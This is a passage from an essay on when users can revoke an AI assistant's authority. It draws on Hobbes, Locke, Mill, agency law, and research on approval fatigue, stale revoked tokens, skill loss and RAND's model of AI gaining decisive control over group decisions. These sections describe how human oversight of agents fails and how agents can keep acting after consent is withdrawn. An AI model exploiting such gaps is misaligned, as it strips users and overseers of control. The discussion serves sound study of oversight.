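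Odzuck concludes that Hobbes words authorisation as unconditional but makes it conditional in effect. As long as there is a sovereign, everything he does counts as his subjects' own act, but he stays sovereign only while he serves the purpose for which they submitted. She thinks Hobbes was addressing both subjects and rulers. He tells subjects that they have no right to complain, and he reminds rulers that they can lose power, so that they will give their subjects no reason to complain. In the Latin edition of *Leviathan*, he recalls the Dutch Revolt of 1566 when he advises rulers to treat ordinary people with respect.

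This reading goes a little further than Hobbes's sentence about protection. Odzuck takes a subject's duty to depend on whether the sovereign's actions and laws threaten the subject's survival. In that sentence, Hobbes mentions only the power to protect, which a strong ruler who neglects his subjects still has. Hobbes's view that people submit in order to survive supports Odzuck, but it is unclear how far Hobbes meant to take that idea.

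Suppose Mara had submitted to her provider on Hobbes's terms, in return for protection against fraud. If the provider's security collapsed, her obligation would lapse. If the provider could still block fraudulent payments but neglected to, her obligation wouldn't clearly lapse under the sentence about protection, though it might on Odzuck's reading if the neglect were dangerous enough. Either way, she couldn't leave just because she wanted to.

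### Locke's trustees

Locke describes government as a trust. In section 149, which appears in Teaching American History's *Second Treatise Chapters 13-15*, he says that a legislature has "only a fiduciary power to act for certain ends", meaning that it holds power for somebody else's benefit. If the legislature plainly neglects or opposes those ends, it forfeits the trust, and the power goes back to the people who gave it. Section 222 applies this to legislators who try to get absolute power over people's lives, liberties and property, and to a ruler who uses force, public money or appointments to corrupt the people's representatives.

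In section 240, Locke asks who is to judge whether rulers have broken their trust. He answers that the people are, because anyone who appoints a deputy must have the power to discard him when he fails. Locke takes this to be obvious in private life and sees no reason why it should be different where the welfare of millions is at stake. Mara's case is closer to the private one he starts from than to the political one he is arguing for.

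Hobbes could reply that this only postpones the fight. Locke partly admits it when he says that if a ruler won't accept the people as umpire, they can appeal only to Heaven, by which he means they may resist by force. But people who can never remove a ruler aren't safe either, and Locke is surely right that someone who appoints a deputy shouldn't need the deputy's permission to dismiss him.

The trust still isn't revocable at will. Locke says in section 243 that once people have set up a lasting legislature, they can't take back their power while that government lasts unless its members forfeit it. If they appointed it for a limited time, the power returns to them when that time ends. He gives lower officials much less protection: an executive who has no share in making laws is accountable to the legislature, which may replace him "at pleasure". A savings assistant is more like one of these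 officials than like a parliament, because Mara doesn't need stable government from it and replacing it on a whim doesn't disrupt anyone else's affairs.

Locke uses "prerogative" to mean a ruler's discretion to act without the guidance of law. He says that when people pass laws to limit this discretion, they take nothing from the ruler that was ever his, because they left it with him only for their own good. Similarly, if Mara cuts the assistant's permissions after a bad month, the provider has no more grounds for complaint than the ruler does.

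In Teaching American History's text, Locke also repeats a saying that the reigns of good princes have always been the most dangerous to their people's liberties. People let a good ruler do as he likes, and his successors then treat this freedom as a right. An excellent AI assistant could create the same danger. Suppose Mara removes one limit after another because her assistant has managed her money so well. The next update then gives all the permissions it earned to a system with no track record.

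### Mill and the man who sells himself

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that the law should not enforce the most extreme irrevocable agreement, a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery. He writes that the principle of freedom can't require that someone should be "free not to be free". We let people decide what to do with their lives out of respect for their freedom. A man who sells himself gives up all future use of that freedom in a single act, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose.

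Mill reaches much the same conclusion as Locke without relying on Locke's claim that people have only limited power over their own lives. He argues that we would have no reason to honour a man's sale of himself into slavery, even if the man fully understood it.

The argument is strong against slavery but weaker against ordinary commitments, such as a year's lease, which take away only a little freedom. Mill grants that life constantly requires people to accept such limits. If Mara locks one savings account until December, she keeps nearly all her freedom, and the lock may even help her do something she couldn't do otherwise.

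In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill gives a reason that applies more widely. We usually trust people to judge their own interests because they have experience of their own lives. Their experience is a much weaker reason to trust them when they make an irrevocable decision about the distant future, because they decide before they have the relevant experience and can't reconsider afterwards. By June, Mara knows what it is like to live with the assistant, which she didn't know in January. But she may already have known well in January how she behaves in shops.

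### Leaving for a bad reason

Suppose the assistant sends Mara a slightly smug message in May about how many takeaways she has ordered, and she cancels the service out of annoyance. This is a poor reason, since the assistant has been right about nearly everything. But on a consent account that allows withdrawal, she doesn't need a good reason. The assistant had authority because she agreed to it, and she has now withdrawn her agreement. She may still owe the provider the rest of the month's subscription, but she has no duty to obey the assistant.

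A pure benefit account has trouble explaining this. By Raz's test, Mara would still do better if she accepted the assistant's directives. Her refusal doesn't affect the answer, because the test is about what would happen if she did accept them. So if the provider emails her the next morning to say that the water bill is due and she must pay it today, the instruction binds her as much as it would have before she cancelled. Few people would think a former customer is still bound in this way.

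A defender of Raz could use the independence condition to say that it matters more for Mara to choose her own services than to choose them well. That is plausible and gives the right result, but it does so by making her decision count even when it is a mistake, which is what the consent theorist wanted. A service that she can end at will therefore needs an element of consent, either alongside the benefit account or within it.

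### Staying without a reason

Now suppose Mara isn't annoyed. She went freelance in March, and her clients pay her at odd times. The assistant still pays all her bills on the first of the month, as it did when she had a salary, and this has cost her two overdraft charges. She doesn't know because she hasn't looked at her statements.

On Raz's account, the assistant lost its authority over the timing of her bills in March, or soon after. On the consent account, it still has that authority, because she agreed to the arrangement and hasn't withdrawn her consent. In January she could have agreed to it only for as long as she had her job, but hardly anyone thinks of that when signing up for an app.

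Locke knew that arrangements can outlast the reasons for them. He describes an English town that survives only in name, with scarcely a sheepcote standing, yet sends as many members to Parliament as a large and rich county. It kept its seats because people went on following the custom, not because anyone had decided it deserved them.

Lapse is harder to act on than revocation, because both sides know when a revocation happens. When the benefit runs out, Mara and the provider may both fail to notice for months, and the payments carry on as before. On the benefit account, she no longer has a reason to defer, but this helps her only if someone checks whether she still benefits. The provider could do some of this checking, for example by asking her to renew the arrangement when her income changes.

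The power to revoke lets a user leave an arrangement she no longer wants, even if it still works. Making her deference conditional on continued benefit also protects her if the arrangement stops working, because her deference then lapses even if she hasn't thought of leaving.

### What agency law allows

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of American agency law, says that a principal can end an agent's authority by telling him so, even if she had agreed not to. The revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. If she breaks a contract by dismissing him early, she may have to pay damages, but he can't go on acting for her.

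The rule has exceptions. Suppose Mara borrows £1,000 and authorises the lender to sell her car if she doesn't repay it. She can't simply withdraw this power, because she gave it to protect the lender. Some shareholders' proxies, which let another person cast their votes, are irrevocable for a similar reason. Even when Mara can revoke an agent's authority, outsiders may still be able to rely on it. If she dismisses an agent but doesn't tell the garage he usually deals with, the garage may still be able to hold her to his next order.

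An agent's authority can also lapse. Traditionally it ended when the principal lost her mental capacity, which was a problem for people who wanted an agent for exactly that situation. The law now lets them sign a durable power of attorney that continues after they lose capacity.

The lender's power is irrevocable because it serves the lender, whereas a savings assistant is supposed to serve Mara. A provider that wanted irrevocable authority over her account would therefore have to justify it by an interest of its own, and relying more heavily on that interest would weaken its claim to be working for her.

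*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the same body of law to argue that websites should usually admit AI agents that act for their users. On this account, when Mara sends an agent to a website she is entitled to use, she keeps the entitlement and changes only how she exercises it. The agent owes her loyalty, care and obedience, and it would wrong her if it used her access to collect training data for the company that built its model. If this is right, nobody has to return the entitlement to her when she dismisses the agent.

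They compare the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient. The comparison supports their point that blocking a representative can amount to blocking the person she represents. It is less helpful on revocation, since an unconscious patient can't dismiss her surrogate, while Mara can dismiss an assistant whenever she likes.

### A right to delegate

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, build revocation into their definition. Their paper is an economic analysis of who should decide whether AI agents may operate inside people's accounts. A delegation right, as they define it, is an account holder's right to authorise an automated proxy to use privileges that she already has. They describe it as "revocable, identity-preserving, scope-limited, and mode-specific":

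- **Revocable:** Mara can withdraw the authorisation and end the agent's access.
- **Identity-preserving:** the agent represents her and doesn't become a new account holder.
- **Scope-limited:** the agent may do only what she has authorised and what she was already entitled to do herself.
- **Mode-specific:** the right covers how she uses the account, by hand or through software, and gives her no new rights against the bank.

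This is close to Azo's view of the emperor, in that the agent uses a power that still belongs to someone else. Zhang and Xu add that delegation is valid only while the account holder continues to authorise it, and that permission for one task must not become a general licence. When Mara revokes her authorisation, the agent's login credentials should stop working, any action in progress should stop, and she should keep her account. In some cases the provider should also delete her data. Real products may not make all of this possible.

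Because revocability is part of the definition, irrevocable arrangements fall outside it, but that doesn't show they are wrong. Zhang and Xu say that delegation without effective revocation would begin to look like a transfer of the account, which seems right. Their proposal would also let platforms refuse agents that don't meet a safety standard, so delegation could end against the user's wishes. Mara's bank, for example, could shut out an unsafe assistant that she wanted to keep.

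### Asking the assistant to ignore her

Sometimes a person wants an arrangement because she won't be able to end it. Suppose Mara has put aside £3,000 for a nursing course that starts in December. In January she tells the assistant to lock the money away and to ignore her if she asks for it back, but in June she does ask.

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the song of the Sirens, which lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain precommitment, in which a person limits her later choices because she expects to choose badly.

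The benefit account can support such a lock for the same reason it can support the £200 limit. Both help her by holding when she is tempted, and a lock that opened whenever she asked would be of little help then.

Consent is less helpful, because she has expressed two conflicting wishes and respecting one means overriding the other. She can't solve the problem by making a promise to herself. Hobbes explains in chapter 26 of *Leviathan* that someone who can bind can also release, so a man who is "bound to himself only, is not bound".

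Involving the provider doesn't obviously help either, because Mara can release it from a promise it made to her to keep the money locked. To bind herself, she would have to give up her right to the money until December, as people do when they open a fixed-term savings account. The bank owes them a sum on a set date, rather than acting as their agent, and may refuse to pay it earlier.

### Three kinds of lock

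The provider could release the money at once, release it after a delay or refuse to release it before December. To compare these policies using invented figures, suppose Mara asks for the money ten times. Nine of the requests come from passing urges, and each would lead her to spend £100 that she later regrets spending. The tenth comes when her car breaks down, and waiting until December for the money would cost her £1,500 in lost work and expensive credit. If she has to wait three days, seven of the nine urges fade, but the late repair costs her £300.

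| Policy | Cost of the urges | Cost of the breakdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Immediate release** | £900 | £0 | £900 |
| **Three-day wait** | £200 | £300 | £500 |
| **No release** | £0 | £1,500 | £1,500 |

With these figures, the wait is best. For someone who gambles, each urge might cost £1,000 instead of £100. Immediate release would then cost £9,000 and the wait £2,300, while no release would still cost £1,500. So a person with a serious problem may be better off with a lock that doesn't open at all. Users of GAMSTOP, a British scheme that lets people exclude themselves from online gambling, choose a period of at least six months and can't cancel it early. Such a lock suits gambling better than savings, because people may suddenly need their savings but nobody needs to place a bet in an emergency.

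Releasing the lock immediately requires no authority over Mara, just as a spending limit that she can lift with a tap requires none. The ordinary rule of agency law also favours immediate release, because the lock doesn't secure anything she owes the provider.

A refusal to release the money can also be legitimate if she knowingly gave up the right to it for a fixed time. Mill's argument against slavery doesn't rule this out, because the lock is temporary and covers a single account. But Hobbes's limits on submission suggest that the lock should open if she needs the money for food or medicine.

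With a waiting period, the provider only has to check whether Mara still wants the money on Thursday, not judge whether her reasons in June are good ones. The figures don't include this advantage. An exception for emergencies requires someone to judge whether a broken car counts, and Mara could easily invent a broken car if she wanted the coat badly enough. She might prefer to let her husband make that judgement, though he might not want to.

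The wait would stop working if Mara could file a request every morning, because she would soon always have a matured one ready to use. The provider could prevent this by asking her to confirm each request on the third day and cancelling it if she doesn't. It could also let her tighten the lock immediately but loosen it only after the wait.

For those three days, however, the provider holds her money against her present will, and only her decision in January entitles it to do so. The waiting period is therefore a small irrevocable transfer inside a relation she can otherwise end. This seems acceptable when she understood the delay, chose its length and can bear the consequences. A six-month wait that she had accepted on page 19 of the terms would be much harder to defend.

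Even a lock that she can't open on request should open when its purpose is gone. If the college cancels the nursing course in August, or she wins a bursary that covers the fees, keeping the money locked until December no longer protects anything she wanted in January. The lock should also open if the provider starts to earn a commission for every month that her savings stay locked, because it is then no longer holding them only for her. Locke would say that it had forfeited her trust. She could list such events when she sets up the lock, so that she doesn't have to argue about them later.

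## Can users still take control back?

Mara has the right to cancel her assistant at any time, but the right does little if she never notices a reason to use it. If she does cancel, the software may keep running for a while, and she may have forgotten how to do the work herself. She may also be choosing what to do next from a list the assistant drew up.

### When approval becomes routine

Many AI agents ask for permission before they act, so the user can refuse each time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these requests are a weak safeguard. The user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe, and the agent produces information faster than she can read it. After enough harmless requests, she stops paying attention to what she approves, which is called approval fatigue.

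They also argue that using agents weakens the abilities a person needs to supervise them, or, in their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". As an automated system gets better, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared for the rare case in which it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train later versions on it. Tired users tend to approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, so this training could produce more such plans. This is a prediction in a position paper, which doesn't document a case of it.

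The evidence for approval fatigue itself is better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. That figure alone is weak evidence, because most of the requests are probably harmless. So Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that did nothing if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

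The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to support a product change, which replaced most of these requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But unless the testers were far more careless than ordinary users, approving each step protects people much less than it seems to. Fatigue alone doesn't easily explain the result, because only 17% of testers caught the command even early on, when they had seen few requests. Many of them may never have been reading closely.

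### Fading oversight, or a different kind?

Perhaps experienced users stop approving each step because they have found a better way to supervise. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

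Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent as it works. Someone who checks every action in advance seldom needs to interrupt, whereas someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. If this interpretation is right, experienced users haven't given up control.

However, people who were tired of approval requests would turn them off too. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that experienced users "don't intervene much more often" and leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It adds that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the change may come from people adjusting their settings.

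The reasons for interrupting don't establish whether users were checking Claude's work. The most common was to give Claude missing technical context or correct it (32%), which suggests that someone was watching. But 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and a user can notice a delay without checking the work. The averages also don't show whether the people who turned approvals off are the ones who interrupt more.

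The important measure is how many serious mistakes people catch while monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, to see whether a supervisor notices them. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous commands tested approval in this way. A similar test of users who only monitor would help decide between the two interpretations.

Even good monitoring suits some tasks better than others. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but Mara can't test a pension fund that way. She also needs enough time to interrupt. She could stop an assistant halfway through a long comparison of energy tariffs, but a payment might go through in a second. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public developer interface are irreversible, so asking people to approve only those would interrupt them far less often than asking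 about every action.

### After Mara has cancelled

Suppose Mara cancels the service at nine on a Friday evening, and at eleven the assistant still moves £90 into savings. This could happen without anyone intending it. When she connected the assistant in January, it received a token, a digital pass that lets software use someone's account without their password. The token records what the software may do and for how long. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents don't change after a system issues it. If the bank checks only that the token hasn't expired, it will accept the eleven o'clock transfer.

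ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* describes agents whose tokens or keys stay valid for hours after someone revokes the agents' permission. Harry Varatharasan of the identity-checking company ComplyCube says that in such cases "the authority is stale". If Mara's assistant held such a token, it could still move her money after she revoked its permission.

The problem grows when agents pass work to one another. If the assistant has given a second agent its own token to compare tariffs, cancelling the assistant's token may not stop the second agent. Ibrahim and Li of Huawei propose treating each delegation as a live record that the system checks whenever an agent tries to act. A delegation could carry a condition such as "expires in 10 seconds", and each agent could pass on only a narrower permission than it had received. If Mara removed her own delegation,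 every delegation that depended on it should then fail the check.

It's hard to say how often agents use permissions that people have withdrawn. ITPro gives no count and relies largely on executives at technology companies. It does give figures for websites that ignore people's refusal to be tracked. After Google removed a privacy control from its Analytics service, the share of US sites ignoring an opt-out signal rose from 81% to 87%. In Europe, the share that went on tracking people who had rejected cookies rose from 52% to 56%. The increases may have other causes, but even the earlier figures show that most of these sites ignored a clear refusal without needing AI agents to do so.

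### Forgetting how to do the job

A user who has removed an assistant still has to manage without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, looked for evidence that doctors lose skills after working with AI and found only one study that measured this directly. Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. They compared the colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they performed without it in the three months after.

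Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The season or some other change at the centres could also have contributed. The study is still a serious early warning, because the doctors were experienced and the period was short.

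Mara's skills are less demanding. She could relearn how to pay an electricity bill in an evening. But she would lack the information that has built up in the assistant, such as which bills fall due when, which payments her husband now expects it to make, and why it started setting aside £30 a month in March. A provider could make leaving much easier by giving her a list of all this. Leaving is harder for organisations. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says that once AI is part of many decisions, removing it may be very costly, and people may no longer have the expertise to take over.

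Skill loss is also a problem for the benefit account. Mara used to miss 10 bills in a hundred. Suppose that after two years without practice she would miss 20, and that a bad update makes the assistant miss 15. In January, an assistant that bad would have failed Raz's test. Now it would pass, but only because Mara's own skill has declined.

Raz's defenders could say that Mara has a third option, which is to get back into practice. If she would soon return to missing one in ten, she has good reason to stop deferring, even though her first months alone would go badly. This seems right, but it means the test has to include what she could do after a reasonable effort and what deferring has done to her ability, as well as how she compares with the assistant today.

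### Choosing from the assistant's list

The assistant can also influence what Mara does by choosing which options she sees. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, includes this influence in a mathematical model of how groups lose control of their decisions. The model uses social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. A coalition is decisive if it can settle a choice when its members agree, and minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

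Suppose five households on Mara's street vote on the car-charging schedule, and three votes win. Any three households are then a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten such trios. AI could reduce the households' control in three ways:

- **Disenfranchisement:** fewer people take part in the decision. The street leaves more of the work to software and cuts the committee to three households. Two votes now win.
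- **Enfranchisement:** AI systems become members of the group. Two of the five households hand their votes to AI agents, so only one of the ten winning trios consists entirely of people.
- **Agenda control:** AI selects the options. All five households still vote, but the software shows them only three of the forty schedules that would work.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. In the example, disenfranchisement reduces the size of the minimal coalitions and enfranchisement changes their membership. Agenda control is harder to detect because the same ten trios still decide among the three schedules, so a count of the final votes would look the same as before. Someone would have to check what the software left out. Moon and Boudreaux therefore want tests of AI systems to cover which alternatives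 reach the people who decide.

Their model has an end state in which one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be a small group of humans or a group of AI systems. Boudreaux worries about the second case, because people would then regain control only if the systems gave it back.

In the interview he suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many matters the system handles. He cares most about the trend, since each step towards delegation may be sensible on its own. But overrides are an ambiguous sign. Mara will overrule her assistant less often if she has stopped thinking, but also if it has improved. And if it shows her only three of forty energy tariffs, she can reject two and feel in charge without having seen the other 37.

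The model shows how a group could lose control, but it doesn't show that any group has. It also concerns collective decisions, so most of it doesn't apply to one woman and her savings. Agenda control does apply, because Mara can't choose a tariff she has never heard of. Boudreaux lays out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. Mitchell and colleagues recommend much the same for people who supervise agents. If Mara first writes down what she wants from a tariff, she has a better chance of noticing that something is missing.

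### Power that nobody has misused

Suppose the provider has never lowered Mara's £400 threshold or steered her towards its own savings account. Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the US party) would still ask what stops it from doing so. They call it "domination" when someone has power over people who cannot effectively control its use. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master can stop being kind at any time.

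Many liberals think a person is free as long as nobody interferes with her. Republicans think she is free only if she controls any interference she is exposed to, so the two views can disagree about whether someone is free. A £200 limit that Mara can lift with a tap interferes with her but doesn't dominate her, because she controls it. A provider that could rewrite all her settings overnight may dominate her even if it never changes them.

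Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, applies this idea to AI systems in areas such as healthcare and public administration. Maas calls the people who develop and deploy a system its "shapers" and the people who live with the results the "affected". Maas attributes the shapers' power to their role in making decisions about the system, to the system's opacity, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for what it does, and to wider social and economic structures that strengthen the shapers and weaken other people's ability to challenge them. Even when those in charge behave well, Maas argues, living under unaccountable power is bad for people because they can never be secure against abuse.

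Mara probably does not worry about her £400 threshold, and she is better placed than a hospital patient, who can seldom choose the hospital's software. But Maas, following the political theorist Frank Lovett, treats domination as a matter of degree. It increases with how much the weaker party depends on the stronger, how far the stronger party's power reaches and how arbitrarily that power can be used. Being able to leave makes Mara less dependent on the provider. If she can no longer manage her bills herself, or her cancellation takes effect only when a token expires, she is more dependent than one would expect from her contract.

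Anthropic's change to Claude Code is an example. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that new sessions on several plans would use the automated check by default from 14 August. Users who had set their own default might get a one-time prompt about switching, and anyone could change modes with a keyboard shortcut. The check stayed optional for Enterprise customers for the time being, so that their administrators could review the change. If Anthropic's figures are right, the new default is safer for most people. A republican can accept this and still object that the company alone decided how its product would ask for permission, and that individuals got a week's notice while big customers got longer. The domination is slight because users had notice and could easily switch back, but it would be much more serious if an update removed manual approval altogether.

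Republicans can argue that a shop doesn't dominate its customers just because it could double the price of milk tomorrow, since a customer who can walk to another shop hardly depends on this one. The same argument works for a savings assistant only if switching is easy and other providers are under better control, because a new provider with unchecked power would dominate Mara too.

Mara may have agreed to the service, and may do better by following it, yet still be unable to stop the provider from changing it. This is a form of domination that both families of accounts can miss. Maas doubts that explanations alone can help. Even if Mara knows exactly why the provider lowered her threshold, she can't raise it again. Maas recommends outside audits and systems designed to let the people they affect contest their decisions.

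### What would make withdrawal work?

Some remedies limit how long a permission lasts or what it covers, while others make it easier to withdraw. Article 7(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it.

| Remedy | What it mainly fixes | What it costs Mara |
|---|---|---|
| **Expiry date** | Permissions that she has forgotten or that outlive her withdrawal | A bill may go unpaid if she forgets to renew |
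| **Limit by task** | How much an unread approval or a leftover token can do | More setting up, and more requests for anything unusual |
| **Periodic renewal** | Arrangements that no longer benefit her | Time spent reviewing, and the risk that she stops reading |
| **Withdrawal as easy as consent** | Cancellation pages that wear people down | Very little, though she may leave on impulse |

With an expiry date, Mara's permission ends unless she renews it, instead of continuing by default as it did after she went freelance. This is especially useful when authority has lapsed without anyone noticing. Expiry also limits the damage from tokens that still work after she cancels. If each token lasts an hour, the assistant can act for at most an hour after she cancels, and for half an hour on average if she cancels at a random moment. But this works only if the system checks that she still consents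 before it issues the next token. For bills, the assistant should warn her before her permission runs out and go back to sending reminders once it has, so that she doesn't miss a bill while on holiday and pay a £15 late fee.

Limiting an assistant by task would stop one that is only allowed to pay bills from buying shares, but it can't easily prevent harmful combinations of permitted tasks. ITPro describes an agent with permission to read a company's customer records and separate permission to write to its marketing system. When the agent moves customer data into the marketing system, it uses the data in a way the customers never agreed to. Mara might let her assistant read her transactions and email her landlord, but not want the landlord to learn what she spends on wine. She would have to restrict what the assistant can use the information for, as well as which tools it can use.

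Renewal can bring back the problem of routine approval. If fifteen services each asked Mara to renew every month, she would get 180 requests a year and probably agree to nearly all of them. Each service would do better to ask once a year and give her information she can judge it by, such as how many bills the assistant paid late and what that cost her. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This may be partly because plans more often need changing, but it suggests that people think about a request when it gives them something substantial to consider.

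The GDPR rule would stop a provider from taking Mara's consent with one click and then making her telephone on a weekday to withdraw it. But the rule covers consent to the use of personal data, and a company can sometimes rely on another legal ground, such as needing the data to carry out a contract. The rule also doesn't ensure that every token stops working after she withdraws, and it needs enforcement, since some European sites ignore users' rejection of cookies. An easy exit could conflict with the three-day wait Mara might choose for her savings, but a bank can lock her money for three days without continuing to use her data for anything else.

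These measures do little about lost skills. To maintain skills, Mitchell and colleagues recommend regularly doing the work without AI. Mara could pay her own bills for two months a year. With six bills a month and one in ten missed, she would miss about 1.2 bills a year and pay about £18 in late fees, but she would stay in practice and learn whether she can manage alone and whether the assistant still does better. The harm could be greater in medicine, where patients might suffer from mistakes a doctor makes while practising without AI.

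The provider's power to change the assistant needs a different safeguard. Mara's permission could end whenever the provider makes a change that matters to her, such as a new model, a different threshold or a commission on what the assistant recommends. She could then accept the change or leave, and an outside auditor could check that the provider had declared its changes honestly. Small security fixes would have to be exempt, or she would soon go back to clicking "agree" without reading.
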